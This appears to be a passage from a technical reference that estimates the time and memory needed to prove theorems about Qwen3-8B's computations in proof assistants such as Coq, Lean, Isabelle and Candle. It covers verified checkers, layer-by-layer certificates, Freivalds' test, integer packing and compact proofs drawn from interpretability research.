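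Several cores can share the work, since the rows of a matrix are independent. A user could prove a separate lemma for each group of rows and combine the results. With 100 cores, the estimate for the 1,000-token prompt in Coq machine code falls to between 36 minutes and 6 hours, if the extra bookkeeping takes little time.

The compiled Lean estimate of a nanosecond per operation applies only to machine floats. In *TorchLean*'s controller experiment, code that used an explicit float32 model was about 80,000 times slower than PyTorch.

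### Memory for the weights

Alibaba distributes the weights of Qwen3-8B in bfloat16, at 2 bytes each. Inside a prover, each weight can take far more space. The estimates in the next table are based on how OCaml and Isabelle's ML system store data, assuming 8-byte machine words.

| Representation | Bytes per weight | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Packed bfloat16 | 2 | 16 GB |
| Packed 64-bit floats | 8 | 66 GB |
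| Array of pointers to separate floats | 24 | 200 GB |
| List of separate floats | 40 | 330 GB |
| Coq term for a list of float constants | 88 | 720 GB |
| Coq term for a list of binary numbers | about 700 | 6 TB |
| Isabelle term for a list of long fractions | at least 2,700 | 22 TB |

Each weight in the Coq list of float constants takes 11 words, or 88 bytes: 3 words for the application of the list constructor, 4 for the array holding its three arguments, 2 for the constant's node and 2 for the float itself.

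The Isabelle figure assumes weights written like those in Brucker and Stell's handwritten compass network, where one entry is 28655481338500977/100000000000000000. Its numerator and denominator together have 112 binary digits, and each digit adds at least three machine words to the term.

The largest memory figures shrink if the prover stores equal subterms only once. Bfloat16 has only 65,536 bit patterns, so a model has at most that many different weights, and storing each of them once takes almost no space. The list structure still takes 56 bytes per weight in Coq, or 460 GB in total, which fits in the memory of a large server but not an ordinary workstation.

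Lean can store the weights more compactly because its kernel can hold a natural number of any size as a single literal. A user could pack a row of 4,096 weights into one 65,536-bit number, and the kernel would extract each weight with shifts and remainders. Preferably, it would first split the row in half several times so that the shifts do not repeatedly copy long numbers. The whole model would fit into about 1.7 million literals and take slightly more than 16 GB. Even a complete feed-forward matrix, at 101 MB, would be below the kernel's default limit for one number.

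Loading the weights also takes time. Written as text, the long Isabelle fractions need about 40 characters each, so the source file would be 330 GB. An importer can avoid this file by constructing terms directly, but the kernel still has to type-check them. At a guess of 1 to 10 microseconds per weight, type-checking would take 2 to 23 hours, which could easily be longer than a single-token pass. The prover only has to do this once, however many inputs follow.

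### Softmax, normalisation and rounding

The estimates assume that the model rounds numbers to a fixed length. Without rounding, a tripling in length at each layer would make the numbers about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ times as long after 36 layers. Reproducing a particular implementation's rounding exactly could make each operation several times slower.

Exponentials and square roots also take time to compute. In each layer of Qwen3-8B, the feed-forward part computes one exponential for each of its 12,288 hidden units, and each attention head computes one for every visible token. A one-token pass needs about 444,000 exponentials, and a 1,000-token prompt needs about a billion. Normalisation adds roughly 1,500 square roots per token. The model performs thousands of multiply-accumulates for every exponential, so exponentials add much to the total time only if they are extremely slow.

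With exact real arithmetic, the exponentials can take longer than the matrix arithmetic does at Coq's bytecode speed. *Certified Exact Transcendental Real Number Computation in Coq* (2008) computed expressions to 20 decimal places with `vm_compute` on a 1.4 GHz laptop. The square root of e/π took 1 second, and three nested exponentials took 146 seconds. *Type classes for efficient exact real arithmetic in Coq* (2011) describes a later implementation that was generally more than 100 times faster. If an exponential takes 10 milliseconds, a one-token pass spends about 74 minutes on exponentials, and a 1,000-token prompt spends about four months.

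Few theorems about a language model need 20 decimal places. Approximating an exponential by a short polynomial in hardware floats, with a proved error bound, might take 5 microseconds, so the exponentials for one token would take about 2 seconds.

### Test sets and regions

A benchmark of 10,000 questions with 1,000 tokens each requires about 7 × 10¹⁶ multiply-accumulates. On one core, this takes 220 years at 0.1 microseconds per operation, or 2.2 years at 1 nanosecond. The questions are independent, so 1,000 cores would reduce these times to 82 days and 20 hours, respectively. Proving an accuracy score is therefore possible with compiled code and a large computer, but very slow with Coq's in-kernel evaluators.

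Statements about all inputs in a region are much harder to prove. An interval version of a multiply-accumulate needs two products and two sums, plus outward rounding. In attention, where both factors are intervals, it generally needs four products. An interval pass might therefore take 2 to 10 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

That would be feasible, but the resulting bounds would be useless. The layer in the earlier example, with 4,096 random weights per neuron, could widen an interval by a factor of about 51, and Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with several matrices each. Tighter methods trace linear bounds backwards from every hidden unit. The model has 442,368 such units in its feed-forward parts, and an average backward pass covers half the layers. A single token would therefore need about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ multiply-accumulates, which would take 15 years with Coq's bytecode or 18 days at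 a nanosecond each. The bounds may still be too loose to prove anything interesting.

Automated verifiers outside proof assistants struggle with far smaller networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems about neural network code in C, accounting for floating-point arithmetic. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, about 48,000 times fewer than Qwen3-8B. On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and about 3% incorrectly. A faster kernel would help with regions only if someone also finds much better proofs for it to check.

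### Every relevant weight must be read

Some of this work is unavoidable. Before accepting a true statement about a network, a sound checker has to read every weight that could make the statement false if changed. If it skipped such a weight, and the weight were changed so that the statement became false, the checker would run exactly as before and still accept it.

Proving most statements about Qwen3-8B's output on a particular prompt requires reading nearly all of the 7.57 billion weights used in the calculation. Packed in bfloat16, they occupy 15 GB, which a computer can read from memory in a few seconds. At the speeds in the list-reversal test with 256 elements, reading them from a list would take Candle about 10 minutes, HOL4 9 hours and Isabelle 3.5 days.

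This lower bound does not grow with the length of the prompt. A forward pass on a 1,000-token prompt uses each matrix entry in the layers 1,000 times, but a checker might need to read each entry only once. In principle, checking a proof could therefore take far less computation than running the forward pass.

The bound applies to the first proof about a network but not necessarily to later ones. A user can read the weights once to prove a lemma that summarizes them, such as an upper bound on a matrix norm, and then use it in any number of theorems. Murray's robustness certifier works this way. Its constants depend only on the weights, so the same constants can be used for every test input.

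Qwen3-8B allows a simple example. Just before the last matrix, the model divides its vector of 4,096 numbers by their root mean square, which leaves a vector of length at most 64. It then multiplies entry j by a learned factor gⱼ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score of token i satisfies

$$|\mathrm{score}_i| \;\le\; 64\,\sqrt{\sum_j (w_{ij}\, g_j)^2}$$

for every prompt of every length, in exact arithmetic. Proving numerical bounds for all 151,936 tokens means reading only the last matrix and the factors, about 8% of the weights. At Coq's bytecode speed, this takes a few minutes.

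The theorem covers infinitely many prompts but does not determine which token scores highest. Summaries that describe how the model responds to small changes would be more useful, but they become looser with each layer. Norm bounds for the random matrices discussed earlier roughly double at each layer, so over 36 layers they grow by a factor of about 69 billion.

### Where the extrapolation could be wrong

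The operation count is the most reliable part of the estimate. It follows from the published matrix sizes, and the work it omits, such as normalisation and vector addition, is well under 1% of the total for a short prompt.

The times per operation for Coq with hardware floats are also fairly reliable at the scale of the benchmark, since they were nearly constant for matrices between sizes 200 and 400. But even the size-400 matrix has only 160,000 entries and largely fits in a processor's cache, whereas the language model has 8.19 billion weights, most of which have to come from main memory. The garbage collector may also repeatedly scan hundreds of gigabytes. Either effect could make Coq several times slower than the estimates in the table. Newer hardware would help a little, since both the Coq and Candle timings come from 2017 desktop processors.

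The estimate for rewriting could be too low by orders of magnitude, because the time per step in Isabelle depends on the size of the surrounding term, and the tests only covered lists of up to about 2,000 elements. If the simplifier had to handle a term containing a whole weight matrix, each step could take thousands of times longer. To avoid this, a user would need to hide the weights behind named constants and unfold one row at a time.

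The Lean estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 in either direction. Benchmarking a single 4,096-entry row would narrow this range considerably, and would take between 0.04 and 4 seconds at 10 microseconds to 1 millisecond per multiply-accumulate.

Memory is the most likely cause of an outright failure. The table includes only the finished terms, but parsing and type-checking create temporary copies, and a recursive function can run out of stack space on a very long list. Splitting the model into many small files would reduce both problems. Timing a small network would not reveal them, so the next useful experiment after testing a single row is to load one complete layer of 193 million weights and measure the peak memory.

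## Combining reflection, certificates and verified checkers

Running Qwen3-8B on a 1,000-token prompt would take days or weeks with Coq's fastest evaluators, and decades or centuries with the rewriting provers. The kernel does not have to do all of this work, and the table compares four ways of dividing it.

| Design | What the kernel does | What else a user has to trust | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
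| Kernel evaluation | Performs every operation of the forward pass | Little, such as a large-integer library in Lean or the processor's floats in Coq | Weights × tokens, at the kernel's speed |
| Native evaluation | Checks the argument that starts from the computed result | The compiler, its runtime and any replaced library code | Weights × tokens, at compiled speed |
| Verified checker | Checks the checker's correctness proof once | The operating system and a formal model of the processor | Size of the certificate, at compiled speed |
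| Layer summaries | Checks a lemma about each layer and joins the lemmas | Nothing | One pass over the weights, but the bounds may loosen with depth |

Kernel and native evaluation mostly suit statements about particular inputs. A verified checker can also accept certificates about whole regions of inputs, and layer summaries can in principle cover every input.

### CakeML and Candle

A verified checker still needs a compiler, and a compiler that mistranslates the checker makes its correctness proof worthless. CakeML is a programming language in the ML family whose compiler has a machine-checked correctness proof in HOL4. A user could build a checker for neural network certificates in four steps:

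1. Define the checker as a function in HOL4 and prove that it accepts only correct certificates.
2. Use a tool that translates the function into CakeML code and proves that the code computes the same function.
3. Run the CakeML compiler on this code inside HOL4's logic. This gives machine code and a theorem that it behaves like the source code.
4. Run the machine code on the certificate.

This removes the compiler from the trusted base, but the result of step 4 is only a line of output. To use it in another proof, the user has to add it to the logic as an axiom or through an oracle.

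Candle, itself a CakeML program, avoids this last problem for computations. Abrahamsson and Myreen introduced its kernel's built-in interpreter in *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (2023). The kernel's soundness proof covers the interpreter, so the interpreter's results are ordinary theorems. Candle does not store proofs, so the soundness proof only has to show that a derivation from the basic rules exists for each result.

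The interpreter works on natural numbers and pairs, and users can nest pairs to make lists. Before running a program, it replaces each function name with a position in a table, so finding a function's definition takes constant time. Abrahamsson and colleagues timed it on a program that lists the primes up to 2,048. Candle took 9 milliseconds, rewriting in HOL4 took 24 seconds and Isabelle's simplifier took 132 seconds. A planned version of the interpreter was almost twice as fast in early tests.

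The same interpreter in HOL4 makes step 3 much more practical. Compiling the CakeML compiler's own backend inside the logic used to take about 14.5 hours and now takes about 45 minutes. Type inference for Candle's source code fell from about two hours to less than a second, plus up to two minutes for a translation that runs first.

For a neural network, the restriction to natural numbers means using integer codes and representing negative numbers in some other way.

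Verification does not have to make a checker much slower. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) compares a verified checker with an unverified prototype, both for programs that count the solutions of Boolean formulas. On the 76 larger problems, the verified checker typically took 3.54 times as long, and the ratio stayed about the same for longer proofs.

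### Splitting a proof by layer

A forward pass seems to be sequential, because each layer needs the previous layer's output. An outside program can remove this obstacle by running the network first and saving the activations h₀, h₁, …, h_L between the layers. The prover then has to check L separate lemmas:

$$\mathrm{layer}_i(h_{i-1}) = h_i$$

Substituting each equation into the next proves that the network turns h₀ into h_L. The saved activations are a certificate, and if any activation is wrong, at least one lemma fails. The lemmas do not depend on each other, so 36 processor cores can check the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B at the same time. For a 1,000-token prompt, the certificate contains about 152 million numbers. If the user names each list of activations, the kernel can join the lemmas without comparing the numbers again.

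Checking only some of the layers would take less computation, but would not prove the result. If one of 36 lemmas is false, a random sample of nine will miss it three times out of four. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes cryptographic proofs for language models of up to 70 billion parameters, offers both random sampling and full coverage.

Lemmas about regions compose in a similar way. Each one states that if a layer's input lies in a set Sᵢ₋₁, its output lies in Sᵢ. The choice of sets determines how strong the final theorem can be. In the two-input network from the start of this reference, adding the inequality h₁ − h₂ ≤ 3/8 to the first layer's lemma improves the final lower bound from −5/2 to the exact minimum, −7/4. Gokavarapu's rules also join certificates for separate pieces of the input region.

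### Freivalds' test

Matrix products take up most of the time in each lemma. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that can check a product with less work than computing it. Let W be a matrix with m rows and n columns, let the k columns of X be the layer's inputs for k tokens, and let Y be the claimed product. The test picks a random vector r and checks whether

$$(r^{\mathsf T} W)\,X = r^{\mathsf T} Y$$

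The brackets matter. Computing rᵀW first takes mn multiplications, and the other two products take nk and mk. Computing WX directly takes mnk.

The largest matrices in a layer of Qwen3-8B have 12,288 × 4,096 entries. For 1,000 tokens, the test takes about 67 million multiplications instead of 50 billion, about 750 times fewer. For a single token it saves nothing, because computing rᵀW alone takes as many multiplications as computing the layer's output.

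If the user picks each entry of r at random from q values, a wrong Y passes with probability at most 1/q. Suppose Y has an error in row i of some column. Once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of rᵢ makes the two sides agree in that column.

However, passing the test does not prove that Y is correct. With r = (3, 5), errors of +5 in the first row and −3 in the second cancel, since 3·5 − 5·3 = 0. A kernel can prove that Y passed for this r, and that few choices of r would let any particular wrong Y pass, but neither theorem implies Y = WX. The argument for trusting Y also depends on the user having picked r at random after the outside program had fixed Y, which happens outside the logic.

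Several systems use the test where very strong evidence is enough. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) lets a laptop or desktop check the matrix products of a language model that runs on an untrusted server. It also avoids the problem with single vectors. Because the weights stay the same, each weight matrix can be multiplied in advance by the matrix of an error-correcting code. The code spreads even a single wrong output over many positions, so checking a few random positions is enough to find it.

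For a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, the client's work took 7.27 milliseconds, including hiding its input from the server. Computing the product locally would have taken 135 milliseconds. Maverick converts weights and inputs to integers. On the three models tested, this changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.2%.

Cryptographic proofs can cover more of the computation but take longer. Merbaum and colleagues quote figures for FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system, on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4. Proving one token's computation after a 1,024-token prompt took 58.8 seconds on an H100 GPU, and verifying the proof took about 21 seconds. Such proofs also leave a small chance of error, so they are not kernel theorems either.

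Freivalds' test is weaker with floating-point numbers, because rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even when the product is correct, so the test needs a tolerance. In experiments in *Kernel Contracts* (2026), where "kernel" means a GPU routine, the test always missed a single error half as large as the tolerance and always found one 1.5 times as large. With ten random vectors on an H100, the test took 8.1% as long as computing the product for matrices of size 4,096, but 185% as long for size 1,024. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a variant with normally distributed random numbers, because softmax produces floating-point values that do not fit the exact integer version.

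### From a random test to a proof

The test becomes a proof if r is instead (1, t, t², …) for a large number t, and all the outputs are whole numbers from 0 to t − 1. The product of r with a column of outputs is then a number whose base-t digits are those outputs, so two such products are equal only if every digit matches.

For example, take t = 100 and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

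The columns of W become the numbers 302 and 401. Then 5 · 302 + 6 · 401 = 3916, and the base-100 digits of 3916, read from the right, are the two entries of Wx, 16 and 39.

Packing replaces thousands of small multiplications with one long one, though it does not reduce the number of bits to process. Lean's kernel passes long multiplications to the GMP library, so it avoids most of the overhead of handling terms. Packing also works for a single vector.

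### One layer of Qwen3-8B

Suppose a user has quantised Qwen3-8B's weights and activations to signed 8-bit codes. Adding 128 to each code gives a number from 0 to 255, and a short calculation afterwards corrects for the shift. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs, each sum is at most 4,096 × 255², or about 266 million. The longest sums, with 12,288 terms, also stay below 2³², so t = 2³² works for the whole layer.

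The kernel could prove the lemma for one layer and one token like this:

1. An importer packs every matrix column into a natural number. Matrices that share an input can share packed columns. The weights of the layer take about 770 MB in this form.
2. The kernel multiplies each packed column by its activation and adds the results. This takes 24,576 long multiply-accumulates instead of 193 million ordinary ones.
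3. It splits the results into 38,912 digits, corrects for the added 128s and rounds each number back to 8 bits.
4. It computes attention, and uses lookup tables for exponentials and other nonlinear functions.
5. It compares the output with the saved activations.

The previous section's guess was that Lean's kernel needs 10 microseconds to 1 millisecond for a multiply-accumulate. If a packed multiply-accumulate takes about the same, plus 10 microseconds for the long arithmetic, step 2 takes 0.5 to 25 seconds. At 10 microseconds to 1 millisecond per digit, step 3 takes 0.4 to 39 seconds. The layer would then take about a second to a minute per token, excluding attention. The float32 model would take half an hour to two days.

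For each token in a 1,000-token prompt, each of the 32 attention heads attends to about 500 tokens on average. Each head needs an exponential, a rounding and a packed multiplication for every token it attends to, which adds about 50,000 steps per prompt token. One layer would take between 25 minutes and 32 hours for the whole prompt, and the whole stack would take no longer if each layer ran on its own core. This method combines kernel evaluation with a certificate for the activations, and it requires trusting only Lean's kernel and GMP. Other kernels can repeat the whole calculation.

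These figures are untested, and memory may again be the main obstacle. Step 2 creates about 1.5 GB of intermediate numbers per token, so the user would have to split the lemma further if the kernel keeps them all. The theorem would apply only to the quantised model. Maverick's good accuracy does not guarantee that this model would be accurate, because Maverick returns to floating point between matrix products. The 32-bit digits leave room for 10-bit activations if 8 bits are not enough.

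### Compact proofs

Packing reduces the computation needed for each forward pass, but proving a statement about every input needs a different approach. One option is to use an explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward part. Each transformer receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and should return the largest, which it does about 99.9% of the time.

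The networks give much more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, and each network copies the number that gets the most attention.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program, given any weights, never returns more than the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on the actual weights. This is the same division as in reflection, although Gross and colleagues wrote the theorems as ordinary mathematics and did not run the programs in a kernel. They compared 102 strategies, including these:

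| Strategy | Operations, approximately | Proved accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating out averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The simplified sequences contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Attention computes a weighted average, so if the network is right on the relevant simplified sequences, it is also right on the original one. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points.

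The next strategy needs about a sixteenth of the computation but gives much looser bounds, because it bounds parts of the network separately. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately is fast, but each may reach its minimum at a different y, so the sum of the two minima can be lower than the true minimum. Moving the average of g over z from the second term to the first reduces this mismatch, and here it doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

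A good explanation can still give a useless bound if the proof must use worst-case bounds for everything the explanation leaves out. The matrix that determines attention between numbers is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next strongest. Approximating the whole matrix by this pattern causes little error. But approximating each of its factors separately, and assuming that their errors combine in the worst way, gives an error bound orders of magnitude too large, which makes the proved accuracy trivial.

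Later work extended the method to feed-forward layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. They found that each neuron acts like a rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. The exact area is

$$\tfrac23 \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a frequency that the network has learned. This is largest when c is the correct sum. Bounding the difference between the rectangles and the curve gives a nontrivial bound on the layer in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running all 3,481 input pairs. A proof that has to read every weight cannot do much better.

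Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation. Because of this network's symmetry, one forward pass is enough to check it on all 14,400 input pairs. The program then bounds how far the real network can differ from the idealised one. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

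The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but for about half it proved nothing. Many of these networks lacked the structure that the explanation describes. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound for any network. A user therefore cannot assume that an explanation of one network will work for another with the same task and architecture.

All these proofs needed people to study the networks first. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, a simpler network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. If εᵢ bounds the reconstruction error after layer i, then

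$$\varepsilon_i \le K_i\,\varepsilon_{i-1} + \delta_i$$

Here Kᵢ is an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify an error, and δᵢ is the new error from treating the features as simpler than they are. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within single feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

The recursion shows that a large model would need small values of K. If every K is 1 and every layer adds the same error δ, the total error after 36 layers is 36δ. If every K is 2, the total grows as fast as the norm bounds in the previous section. A proof can use the fact that some errors cancel only if someone can explain why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists.
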